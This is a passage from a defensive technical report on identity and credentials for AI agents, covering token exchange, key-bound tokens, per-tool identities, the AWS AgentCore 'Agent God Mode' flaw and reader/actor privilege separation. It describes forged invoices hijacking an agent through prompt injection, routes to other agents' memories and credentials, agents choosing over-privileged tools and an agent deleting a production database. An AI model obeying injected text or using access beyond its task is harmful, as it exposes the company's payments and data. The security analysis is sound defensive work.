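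An agent that requests one token with several scopes and audiences is requesting every scope at every audience. If it requests "read" and "write" for both the orders service and the accounting system, the request includes permission to change orders, which the agent never needs. It can avoid this by making a separate token exchange for each service.

Jones and colleagues also explain that an exchange does not tie the new token to the old one. Cancelling the clerk's token doesn't necessarily cancel tokens already issued from it, and a new token can outlast the original. In one of the worked examples in their standard, the original token has 50 seconds left when the server issues a new one that lasts an hour. A company that wants a logout to cancel all these tokens has to build that separately or give the new tokens very short lifetimes.

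The standard lets an authorisation server accept exchange requests from unidentified programs, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who steals a token could then trade it for others. An agent's exchanges are safer if a tool server or broker makes them outside the session. A session that holds the clerk's token can request every kind of token the policy allows the clerk and the agent to have, including kinds the current job doesn't need.

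A tool should exchange the token it receives for one that works only at the next service, rather than forwarding the original. Kasselman and colleagues call forwarding the original an anti-pattern because each service that handles a token gives attackers another place to steal it.

### Why the log needs two names

Token exchange can produce either delegation, where the new token names both the clerk and the agent, as in the table, or impersonation, where it names only the clerk. With impersonation, the orders service cannot distinguish the agent's request from one made by the clerk. An exchange with a subject token but no actor token can only produce impersonation.

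Impersonation is convenient for old services that expect one user per request, but it is a serious problem when something goes wrong. If the log shows that the clerk read 4,000 orders at two in the morning, the company can't tell whether the clerk did it, the agent did it or somebody stole the clerk's login. If the log names only the agent, an investigator can't tell whose authority it was using or which other requests to check. If the log records both names, the company can stop the agent and leave the clerk's own access alone, or the reverse.

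Kasselman and colleagues require an audit record to include the agent, any user it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests. They advise services to log a token's identifier or hash rather than the token itself, so the log doesn't become another source of working credentials.

Tokens don't always record the agent and the user in the same fields. RFC 8693 puts the acting agent in "act", while Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in "client_id" and the user in "sub". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing specifications don't consistently show who acts for whom. Until the industry agrees on one, a company that uses services from several vendors has to check how each service records the agent.

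Delegation is harder to track when an agent calls a second agent, which then calls a tool. RFC 8693 allows a token to list earlier actors inside the entry for the current one. A service must ignore these earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so they serve only as a history. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating this history from one exchange to the next. A dishonest service in the middle of the chain might therefore leave an actor out.

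Some systems don't record the chain. At the July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli described agents that start sub-agents and let them use the parent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the parent. Another participant, Aaron Parecki, replied that existing OAuth features could prevent this sharing. That seems right where developers use those features, but when agents share credentials, a log can't show which of them made a request.

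### Where two limits overlap

A temporary credential can carry fewer permissions than its role. In AWS, a program that assumes a role can attach a session policy, a second list of permissions that applies only to the credentials it receives. (AWS uses "session" to mean the period for which those credentials are valid.) A request succeeds only if both lists permit it, so the session policy can only reduce what the role allows.

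Suppose the invoice agent's role can read every invoice and write to an archive. For today's job, the broker assumes the role with a session policy that permits reading the March invoices. The developer has also mistakenly added permission to delete them.

| Request | Role allows it | Session policy allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a March invoice | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read an April invoice | Yes | No | Refused |
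| Write to the archive | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete a March invoice | No | Yes | Refused |

A session has only the permissions that both its role and its session policy allow. If the policy allows deletion by mistake, the session still can't delete anything, because the role can't. A company can therefore keep one role for the invoice agent and use a session policy to narrow its permissions for each job, instead of creating a new role every time.

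AWS also lets the owner of a resource, such as a storage area, attach a policy to the resource itself. If that policy grants access to the particular temporary session by name, the session policy doesn't limit the grant. Few companies will do this by accident, but someone who audits permissions should know about this exception.

The arrangement also fails if the session can get the role's full permissions by another route. If the broker gives the agent reduced credentials but the agent's machine has the same role attached, generated code can fetch unreduced credentials from the metadata endpoint. The component that assumes the role therefore has to run somewhere the session can't reach.

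An OAuth token's scope likewise can't grant access that the user's account lacks, which is why the Google service agent's token in Unit 42's research could not open Gmail despite its broad scopes. When an agent acts for the clerk, it should be able to do only what the clerk's permissions, the agent's own permissions and the token's scope all allow. A service that checks only the clerk's permissions and the scope won't enforce the agent's limits.

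Transaction tokens, described in another IETF draft, are narrower still. Kasselman and colleagues explain that a service that receives an ordinary access token can exchange it for one tied to a single transaction, with details such as the amount written into it. A thief who finds the token in a crash report can't use it to pay a larger sum. But if a forged invoice tricked the agent into requesting the wrong payment, the token will contain the wrong details.

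### Passwords that a secret store creates on demand

Many databases accept only a username and password, and can't read a signed token from Kubernetes or an authorisation server. A secret store can bridge the gap by creating a new login for each job. HashiCorp's Vault does it in this way:

1. An administrator gives Vault an account on the orders database that can create other accounts, and a template for the new ones, such as "read the orders table".
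2. The order-lookup tool logs in to Vault with its workload identity, for example its Kubernetes token.
3. Vault checks its policy, creates a database account with a random name and password, and returns them to the tool with a lease, which is the period for which they are valid.
4. When the lease ends, Vault deletes the account. An administrator can also end the lease early.

Each job has its own database account, so the database's log records each job's activity separately. If a password leaks, an administrator can cancel that account without interrupting other jobs, whereas changing a shared password would break every program that uses it.

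HashiCorp's pattern for AI agents combines this with a user's identity. The user logs in, and the agent's tool server sends Vault a token issued on the user's behalf. Vault uses the token's contents to choose which kind of database account to create. If a clerk may only read orders, the agent gets an account that can only read them, even if it would get broader access when working for a manager.

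Vault now has an account that can create other accounts, and this admin credential is a valuable target. Vault can also fail to delete an account when its lease ends, for example if the database is unreachable. It tries again later, but until it succeeds the password may still work unless the database enforces its own expiry date.

HashiCorp also supplies Vault Agent, an ordinary program rather than an AI agent, which logs in to Vault for another program and can write the secrets it fetches to a file. Writing secrets to a file suits older programs that read their password from one, but not a machine that also runs code written by a model.

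### Tokens that need a private key

Anyone who copies a short-lived bearer token can use it until it expires. Two standards address this by binding the token to a private key that the rightful holder keeps.

The newer one is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9449. The program generates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key and includes the public key, and the authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. Each time the program uses the token, it also sends a proof, which is a short signed statement containing the request's type and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks that the key used to sign the proof matches the fingerprint in the token, and that the proof describes the request it came with.

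Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce a new proof. A copied proof is also of little use, because it works for only one type of request to one address, and the service can reject proofs that are old or already used. However, the proof doesn't cover the request's body, so a thief who intercepted a token and an unused proof for creating a draft payment could send different payment details to the same address if they acted quickly. The IETF is developing a signature method for workloads that closes this gap because, according to Kasselman and colleagues, it also covers the body.

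Certificate-bound tokens, defined in the 2020 standard RFC 8705, are tied to their holder through the connection instead. They rely on mutual TLS, in which the program presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key, as only the server does in an ordinary encrypted connection. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the program's certificate into the token, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.

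Binding a credential to the program's certificate saves signing every request, but large companies often place a proxy or load balancer in front of a service. It ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, so the service may never see the certificate. The signed proofs used in DPoP pass through a proxy intact, but they aren't tied to the connection, so the service has to guard against copied proofs. A company that controls its whole network may prefer certificates, while one that calls many outside services will usually find DPoP easier.

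Neither standard helps much if the attacker controls the session that holds the key:

| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Key-bound token |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token from a log | Use it anywhere until it expires | Nothing without the key |
| Code running in the session, with the key in a readable file | Copy it and use it anywhere | Copy the token and the key and use them anywhere |
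| Code running in the session, with the key in protected hardware | Copy it and use it anywhere | Have the session sign requests while the access lasts |
| Only a document that the model reads | Whatever the tools accept | The same |

In the third row, protected hardware stops the attacker from taking the key away, but it still signs whatever an authorised program asks it to sign. An attacker running code in the session could therefore prepare DPoP proofs with future dates and use them later from elsewhere. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random value that the service has just issued.

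In the last row, the attacker doesn't need any code in the session, because a forged invoice leads the model to make the request and the harness or the tool signs it. Key binding doesn't stop this attack, because it shows only that the right program sent the request, which is true here.

Kasselman and colleagues' draft states that the language model must not have access to an agent's credentials, so that an injected instruction can't get the model to disclose them. This rule is necessary, but it doesn't keep the credentials away from code the model has written. The draft treats the whole agent as one workload that holds its credentials, and in many products that workload also runs such code.

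*Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)* (Bu, 2026), from the working group's email discussion, proposed a stricter design that would put signing keys, token exchange and proofs of possession behind a component that receives a limited request from the model and can reject it. A confused model would then face a second check that doesn't depend on the model. This component is in effect a broker, much like the one in Hartman's CB4A, and it seems the best place for the key.

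### Standards for agent identity in 2026

Most of the mechanisms in this section are published standards, some more than five years old. The industry has no agreed way to combine them for AI agents. Three organisations are working on one, but none has published a finished standard.

The IETF is the busiest of these. At a June 2026 meeting of its OAuth working group, George Fletcher reported 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months, a count he had made with Claude's help. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), he said this was more than he could process. Several drafts used the same acronym for different things. Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, complained of seeing many solutions without agreement on the problem, and the chair gave priority to the group's existing work. Fletcher also argued that RFC 8693's two fields, one for the user and one for the actor,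 are not enough to represent agents.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has gone furthest. It treats an agent as a workload and explains how SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards fit together, without proposing a new protocol. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-wimse-01* (2026), supporters in WIMSE, the IETF's workload identity group, liked this reuse of existing standards, though one said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted it to explain how the workload and OAuth parts interact, especially in authorisation.

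At the July meeting, others objected to the central premise. One participant opposed adopting the draft for the time being because it conflated definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. The second objection has some force. An assistant that runs on an employee's laptop with a fixed client ID and secret has no cloud platform to confirm where it runs, and such agents tend to accumulate stray credentials. The group adopted the draft anyway, and by 9 September a new version, named AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), had replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, but it doesn't make the text a standard.

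AIMS also depends on other unfinished drafts. In July, the hope was to finish the group's formats for workload credentials and proof tokens by the November meeting in San Francisco. Agent identity was a recurring theme there too, Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, and the programme included a session on tracing what agents do on other people's behalf.

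Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, has designed a new protocol, AAuth, instead of extending OAuth. He told the June meeting that OAuth doesn't have the right foundation for agents and that AAuth already had three deployments. Flanagan (2026) explains in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Hardt's proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and that an unrelated proposal, also called AAuth, would extend OAuth. Pieter Kasselman suggested in June that both approaches have a place, because companies need short-term fixes to their existing systems, while replacing infrastructure can take nearly a decade.

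The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, has a community group on AI and identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenID forms group to address silos between AI and identity communities*, the group identifies gaps but does not draft formal standards. It published a white paper in October 2025, and OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes the advice it sent to the US government in March 2026. The group has since invited vendors to show that their MCP products can work together securely, at Gartner's 2026 identity summit in Las Vegas. The organisers want the event to cover agents that cross from one company into another, where the sender and the receiver may trust different authorisation servers.

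NIST is at an earlier stage. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) describes a planned project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and get authorisation. NIST has also begun a series of articles on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

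A company building an agent now doesn't need to wait for the drafts. Workload identity, token exchange, session policies and key-bound tokens already work, and the drafts mostly reuse them. Depending heavily on one vendor's format for naming the agent and the user would be risky, because that part is the most likely to change. Static API keys remain common, although Kasselman and colleagues consider them unsuitable for agents.

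## How should authority be divided among an agent's tools?

Even a token that expires in five minutes and works only with its owner's key can be used for everything its identity permits until it expires. If all of an agent's tools share one identity, each tool's token can be used for everything the agent can do.

Tools often share one account because that is easy to set up. The manufacturer creates an account for the invoice agent, gives it every permission the job needs and lets all the tools use it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task needs it. *PRISM* (2026) says that mainstream software authorises an agent once for a whole session. The alternative is to give each tool its own identity, with only the permissions it needs.

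### The invoice agent's identities

| Tool | Identity | Permitted actions | Resources | Audience | Token lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | invoice-mail | Read messages | The invoices mailbox | Mail service | 10 minutes |
| Order lookup | invoice-orders | Read an order | Open purchase orders | Orders service | 5 minutes |
| Payment drafter | invoice-drafts | Create a draft | Payments to existing suppliers | Accounting system | 5 minutes |
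| Calculator | None | Add up figures it receives | None | None | None |

The lifetimes are only examples. No identity in the table can approve a payment, change a supplier's bank details or create a user, so a thief can't do those things with any of these tokens.

The accounting system may not offer permissions this narrow. If it offers only "read" and "write" access, the drafter's token can also edit or delete drafts, so the tool's own code has to refuse such requests. The tools also have to run separately, because anyone who controls a process that runs all of them has all three identities.

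### Counting what an attacker gains

The agent has three permissions worth stealing: reading the mailbox, reading orders and creating drafts. The table shows how many of these an attacker gets.

| What the attacker controls | One shared identity | Separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| A token stolen from the order lookup | 3 of 3, until it expires | 1 of 3, until it expires |
| The server that runs the order lookup | 3 of 3, for as long as the attacker controls it | 1 of 3 directly, for as long as the attacker controls it |
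| The model's decisions | 3 of 3, through the tools | 3 of 3, through the tools |

Giving each tool its own identity limits the damage from a stolen token or a hijacked server, but not from a hijacked model. If a forged invoice is used to hijack the model, the model can still call the mail reader, the order lookup and the payment drafter in turn, and each tool will present its own valid token.

The figure for the hijacked server also slightly understates the risk. The model reads whatever the order lookup returns, so an attacker who controls that server can put an injected instruction in an order record. If the model follows it, the attacker can use the other two tools as well. A company should therefore treat a tool's results as outside text unless it trusts both the server and the data behind it.

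Checking one identity at a time can also miss risks that arise when permissions combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining the combined permissions of several agents before deployment. For example, the invoice agent might be given a fourth tool that emails suppliers. Reading orders and sending email are each ordinary permissions, but together they complete the lethal trifecta, and an injected instruction could send one supplier's prices to a competitor.

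Some agents have both a narrow and a broad tool for the same job, and models often choose the broad one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates two remedies: an instruction to prefer the less privileged tool and retry at the same level before escalating, and extra training with the same aim. Leaving the broad tool out of the session is more reliable, if the company can do without it.

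### Agent God Mode

Separate identities don't limit access if each one has permission to use the others' resources. AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore had this problem. If the developer doesn't supply an execution role, the toolkit creates one. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, it bases the role's name on the agent's name, so different agents get different roles.

Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* reports that the permissions in these roles used wildcards, which match every resource of a given type in the AWS account. Ori Hadad published the finding on 8 April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, and called it "Agent God Mode". An attacker who controlled one agent could use its role to:

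- read or alter the memories of every other agent, including their conversations with users;
- run code in any code interpreter in the account;
- download the software image of any agent, along with unrelated images in the same registry;
- start any other agent, including one with more privileges.

A caller also needs to know a memory's identifier to access it. Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier inside, so permission to read images removed this extra protection. Access to an interpreter helps an attacker only if the interpreter's role can do something that the hijacked agent's role can't.

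Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reproduced all four routes with a malicious agent and a victim agent in a test account. The attack took less than a minute. AWS's default logs recorded neither the theft of the memory nor the use of the interpreter. With extra logging switched on, they showed that the malicious agent had written to the victim's memory, but not what it wrote. Torkura's company sells this test, but AWS has confirmed the underlying problem. Both demonstrations began with an agent already under the attacker's control, so they show how far an attacker could get, not how likely a hijacking is.

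AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects, but a version of its *runtime permissions* page warns that the policies this tool creates also grant broad access and are meant for development. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives no access to memories or interpreters, but it still lets the agent download every image in the account's registry for its region. A developer who copies the role should limit that permission to the agent's own image.

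### Why an MCP server must not pass on a token

Each token in the invoice agent's table has one audience, as MCP's authorisation rules require. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS identifies as the current one in September, a client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other audience (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". To call another service, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

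Suppose the order lookup is an MCP server that forwards the agent's token to the orders service. The orders service then has to accept a token meant for the lookup server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why this is dangerous. The agent could send the same token directly to the orders service and bypass any limits or checks in the lookup server. The orders service's log might record the agent as the caller and omit the lookup server. If the accounting system also accepts the token, the tools in effect share one identity, and an attacker who takes over the lookup server can use the token to access the accounting system.

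The same document describes another case of the confused deputy, which arises when an MCP server uses one identity at an outside service for all its clients. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may remember the approval and stop asking. An attacker can then register their own client with the MCP server, get the user to click a link and receive access in the user's name. The MCP server therefore has to ask each user to approve each new client.

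The developer peteski22 (2025) objected in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* that the June 2025 revision forbade forwarding but gave servers no standard way to authenticate to the services behind them. As a result, even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. The 2026 text specifies what kind of token the server needs. Token exchange is one way to get that token, but only if the service behind the server supports the exchange. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, so a company can't assume that a product that uses MCP follows the rule.

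### Separating reading from acting

None of this protects against a hijacked model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. One way to do this is to split the work between a session that reads the text but has no power to act and a separate session or program that acts but never sees the original text.

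Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested privilege separation on an email assistant. They took 22,899 attacks from a public competition, of which 649 succeeded against a single agent running gpt-5-mini, and repeated those 649 on three other designs. In the two-agent designs, a reader summarised the email but couldn't send any, and an actor could send email but saw only the summary. When the summary was structured, it had fixed fields, such as the sender and a list of actions to take.

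| Design | Successful attacks, of 649 |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 |
| Single agent with a structured summary | 92 (14.18%) |
| Reader and actor | 2 (0.31%) |
| Reader and actor with a structured summary | 0 |

The first row is 649 by definition, and a second run of the single agent might have resisted some of those attacks, but luck can hardly explain a fall to two. A more serious limitation is that the attacks weren't written to get through a summary. Even so, in the most secure design, injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries, because fields such as the message summary contained ordinary prose. The actor didn't follow it, but a different actor or a better attack might change that.

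Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, remove the prose altogether. Their reader can pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction. They also limit the length of lists, since a long enough series of numbers could encode text. They compared agents with and without this restriction on three jobs:

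| Job | Completed without / with the restriction | Successful attacks without / with it |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The restriction did not reduce successes in shopping and scheduling, where a score or a time slot contains most of what the acting agent needs. It reduced successes in bug fixing by a third, because the reader could give the location and category of a bug but couldn't pass on the user's description of what went wrong. The method therefore suits jobs whose essential facts can be entered in a form, such as processing an invoice.

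### The secured invoice agent

The manufacturer can use a model to read each invoice and an ordinary program to do everything else.

1. The program fetches one message with the mail reader's identity and gives it to a new reading session, which has no tools, credentials or network connection.
2. The reading session returns the order number, the invoice number, the amount, the currency and the due date.
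3. The program checks the form of the answer. It rejects extra fields, impossible dates, negative amounts and invoice numbers longer than, say, 20 letters and digits.
4. The program fetches the order with the order lookup's identity and checks the answer against it. The currency must match, the goods must have arrived, the amount must not exceed what is still unpaid, and no earlier draft may have the same invoice number from that supplier.
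5. The program takes the supplier's bank account from the company's own records, never from the invoice, and creates a draft with the payment drafter's identity.
6. The clerk compares the draft with the original invoice and approves or rejects it. Any invoice that fails a check also goes to the clerk.

A forged invoice can still hijack the reading session, but that session has none of the three permissions, so the attacker can at most choose the values on the form. A six-digit order number and an amount of up to a million dollars, in cents, together carry about 47 bits of information, or roughly six characters of text.

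The limit can be much tighter. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader for bug reports that can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", or about 1.6 bits per answer. If the reader gives any other answer, fails or takes too long, the surrounding program records "unclear".

Such figures limit how much information an attacker can convey, but not necessarily how much harm it can do. A single false amount is enough for a fraud, even if it takes only a few bits.

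### What can still go wrong

The program can confirm that an amount is plausible, but not that it is right. A supplier could deliver 80 of the 100 boxes ordered and bill for all 100, and the draft would pass if the warehouse had recorded only that a delivery arrived. Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent this kind of misleading data. Eisenach and colleagues likewise note that their bug-report reader can wrongly answer no.

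Replacing the fixed program with a second model, perhaps to deal with part deliveries, can bring outside text back into the acting session, because the order record may contain a note that the supplier typed into a web form. The program can avoid this by giving the model a label in place of the note and inserting the text later, where only the clerk will see it. A false note could still mislead the clerk, but it can't make the clerk's computer call a tool.

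Each invoice also needs its own reading session. If one session reads fifty, a hostile invoice can change what the model reports about the other forty-nine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so the most a hostile file can achieve is to be counted as an invoice.

Convenience may be the most likely cause of failure. When the form lacks something the acting session needs, somebody will be tempted to make an exception and let that session open the original invoice, which removes the protection for that session.

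A similar division can limit what leaves the company. Suppose the agent has to look up a new supplier on the public web. One session can read private records but has no network connection. It sends a question of exactly *k* bytes to a second session, which can search the web but can't read the records. Eisenach and colleagues show that the second session can then reveal at most 8*k* bits about the private data, however many pages it visits, provided the two sessions can't communicate in any other way, such as through the timing of their messages. An attacker could still use a 64-byte question to get a password out, but not a customer list.

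### The clerk's permissions and the agent's

When the clerk starts the invoice agent, the agent could act with the clerk's permissions or with its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the user's authority nor the company's is enough to decide what the agent may do. A user may ask for something the company forbids, and the company may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use.

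An invoice agent with all of the clerk's permissions could approve its own drafts, because the clerk can approve payments. If the system checked only the agent's permissions, any employee who could start the agent could use it to read orders that they can't open themselves. Requiring both the user and the agent to have permission for each action avoids both problems. If the agent also runs overnight, when no user is present, the company can create a separate identity for that job with fewer permissions.

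This works only if the services know who the user is. AWS warns in its documentation that its full-access policy for AgentCore lets a caller obtain a token for any user by supplying a user name, with no check by a login service. It advises companies to deny this permission in production when they can use signed login tokens instead. But AWS's sample role for running an agent includes the permission, so a developer who copies the role has to remove that line.

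MCP lets a client start with few permissions and request more as needed. When a token lacks a required permission, the server identifies the missing one. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that includes it, while a client acting for itself may stop instead. The new token normally keeps the earlier permissions, so a session can accumulate every permission it has ever needed. A company can prevent this buildup by starting a new session for each job.

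### Which actions need approval

Approval takes people's time, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. If the manufacturer receives 300 invoices a day and each takes two minutes to check, the clerk needs ten hours a day to check them all.

Eisenach and colleagues divide authority by whether an action can be undone. In their system, an agent can freely take actions that the software can reverse or that its permissions already limit. For anything else, the agent first discusses the proposal with a second model that has no tools, and they may find a reversible way to do the same job. If they don't, a person decides, and is shown what the action would do instead of the command. The second model can also be persuaded, so it shouldn't have the final say on a payment.

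By this test, the invoice agent can create drafts without approval, because somebody can delete them, but a payment needs approval. The clerk has to approve it in the accounting system, under their own login. If the clerk instead typed "yes" in a chat and the agent then released the money, the agent would need permission to approve payments, and a hijacked model could use that permission without the clerk's consent.

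The manufacturer might decide to release payments below $1,000 automatically when they match an order. A dishonest supplier could then send fifty invoices for $990 and collect $49,500 without anyone reviewing them. The check against the order limits the total to the order's value, but few jobs have such a built-in limit. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

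### Are many narrow identities manageable?

If every tool had its own identity, a company with 40 agents and four tools for each would have 160 identities. Somebody would have to write a policy for each identity, update it when the tool changes and delete it when the tool is retired. According to AWS's documentation for the AgentCore CLI, no single least-privilege policy suits every deployment.

AWS's *Deployment roles* shows how laborious this can be. For one sample project, its developers read the code to work out which permissions the set-up process needed, then found 36 more actions in the usage logs. They deployed the project seven times before the policies were right, and had to split the permissions across three policies because AWS limits a policy's length. This is close to the worst case, because setting up a whole project requires far more kinds of action than looking up an order.

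Busy developers also tend to add permissions and never remove them. This is because a policy that is too narrow makes the tool fail the same day and somebody complains, while one that is too broad causes no trouble until there is an attack or an accident.

Software may eventually help divide this authority. *PRISM* estimates how much an agent's chance of finishing a task falls when it loses a particular tool, then builds roles with as few permissions as possible. These roles reduced what an attacker could reach from 100% to 15.9%, and the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. Missing permissions may not have caused every failure, but if more than one task in five fails, staff may well ask for the old permissions back.

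The number of identities also doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. If ten agents look up orders, they can all use one order-lookup server with one identity, and a session policy can narrow its permissions for each job. The log then has to record which agent made each request.

It isn't worth giving every tool its own identity. A tool that creates drafts and one that reads orders should have different identities, because a thief could do different harm with each. Two tools that read the same orders can share an identity, because stealing separate tokens for both would give a thief no more access than stealing one.

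## How much harm do short lifetimes prevent, and what do they cost?

Separate identities for tools limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, and an expiry time limits how long the token works. How much harm the expiry time prevents depends on how fast the thief works and how soon somebody notices the theft.

### A simple model

Suppose a thief does damage at a steady rate, in dollars an hour. The damage stops when the token expires or when the company discovers the theft and cancels the token, whichever comes first:

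harm = rate of damage × the shorter of (remaining life, time to detection)

If a token lasts for time T and is stolen at a random moment, it has T/2 left on average. A company that always noticed a theft within ten minutes would therefore gain almost nothing by cutting a token's life from a week to a day, because it would nearly always notice the theft before the token expired.

METR took much longer than that. The thief used METR's key for three weeks, or 504 hours, and consumed about $600,000 worth of AI usage, about $1,190 an hour. (The credits were free, so this is their commercial value and not a direct loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.) The table shows the model's predictions for other key lifetimes if the thief steals one key, can't get another, and goes unnoticed for the same three weeks.

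| Lifetime of the key | Average loss | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 30 days | $390,000 | $600,000 |
| 7 days | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 day | $14,300 | $28,600 |
| 1 hour | $595 | $1,190 |
| 5 minutes | $50 | $99 |

Most of the saving comes from the first reductions in key lifetime. An hourly key cuts the average loss by more than 99.9%, and a five-minute key saves only another $545.

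But METR's thief had a way back into the machine. If each key had lasted an hour, a short script there could have copied all 504 as they arrived, and the loss would still have been close to $600,000. In the model, the remaining life then becomes the time the thief keeps access to the source plus the life of the last key they collect.

Expiry still helps a little in that case. Once the staff shut the machine down, the last stolen key stops working within an hour, even if nobody knows which keys the thief took.

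### How quickly thieves use a key

The model assumes that the thief starts at once and continues steadily. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes a test of what thieves do. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys in 300 software images and published the images on public registries over four months, without advertising them.

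In the first round of 100 images, the median time before an AWS key was used was 51 seconds, and all the keys were used within 15 minutes. A key that expired after an hour would still have worked for all of these first attempts. However, about half of the internet addresses involved were used only to check whether a key worked.

Thieves treated the OpenAI keys differently, testing them briefly and then leaving them alone for weeks, until one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours and the account was empty. The researchers suspect that somebody had sold the key in the meantime. A key that expired after an hour would have been worthless to the buyer. Consistent with this, Amazon saw criminals' AI agents give a low value to any key that had been public for more than 30 days, according to *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026).

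Short lifetimes may therefore hurt resellers more than they hurt thieves who use keys themselves. Resellers could adapt, for example by selling access to a hacked machine that keeps supplying new keys.

The rate of damage also varies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which covers thefts of access to AI models that Google's incident responders investigated. Charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. At $100,000 a day, a stolen key that lasts an hour could cost its owner about $4,200. Business Standard (2026) reports a May 2026 case from the security firm CrowdStrike in which an attacker with a long-term key sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. Charges for stolen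 computing usually build slowly, but at that speed even a five-minute key could be expensive.

### Harm that takes seconds

The harm from a deletion can't be measured in dollars per hour, because it happens all at once. The PocketOS agent destroyed a production database with one request, so a token with a minute left would have worked as well as a permanent one.

Suppose a harmful request takes ten seconds and the thief sends it immediately. If a five-minute token is stolen at a random moment, its expiry protects the company only if less than ten seconds remain, a chance of 10/300, or about 3%. For a one-hour token, the chance is about 0.3%.

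Copying data usually takes longer than deleting it, but often not much longer. Heaton reports a case from Microsoft in which an attacker's AI agent went from searching for a secret to taking data from the victim's cloud key store in five minutes. If the data includes other keys, the thief no longer needs the first one. An admin token is worse, because a thief needs only a few seconds to create an account that never expires. NHI Management Group's *Metadata Endpoint Exposure* warns against treating temporary credentials as harmless, because they "still inherit the full privileges of the calling workload".

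For harms like these, scope matters more than lifetime. A token without delete permission can't be used to delete anything, however long it lasts. The Stony Brook test offers some evidence that thieves respond to scope. In its second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and Markovic reports that nobody used any of those to consume model output. Presumably the restrictions blocked the requests thieves wanted to make, so they moved on to other keys.

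Even the narrowest practical scope for an AI model key lets a thief spend money, because the key has to permit paid requests to be useful. A short lifetime and a spending limit are the main ways to reduce that loss. For the invoice agent's accounting token, however, the manufacturer should first make sure that the token can't approve payments or create users, and then decide whether it should last five minutes or an hour.

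### Cancelling a credential takes time

Damage can continue after detection because a large cloud provider checks credentials on many servers, and changes reach them at different times. AWS says permission changes may not take effect for several seconds or longer. In the model, this delay adds to the time to detection.

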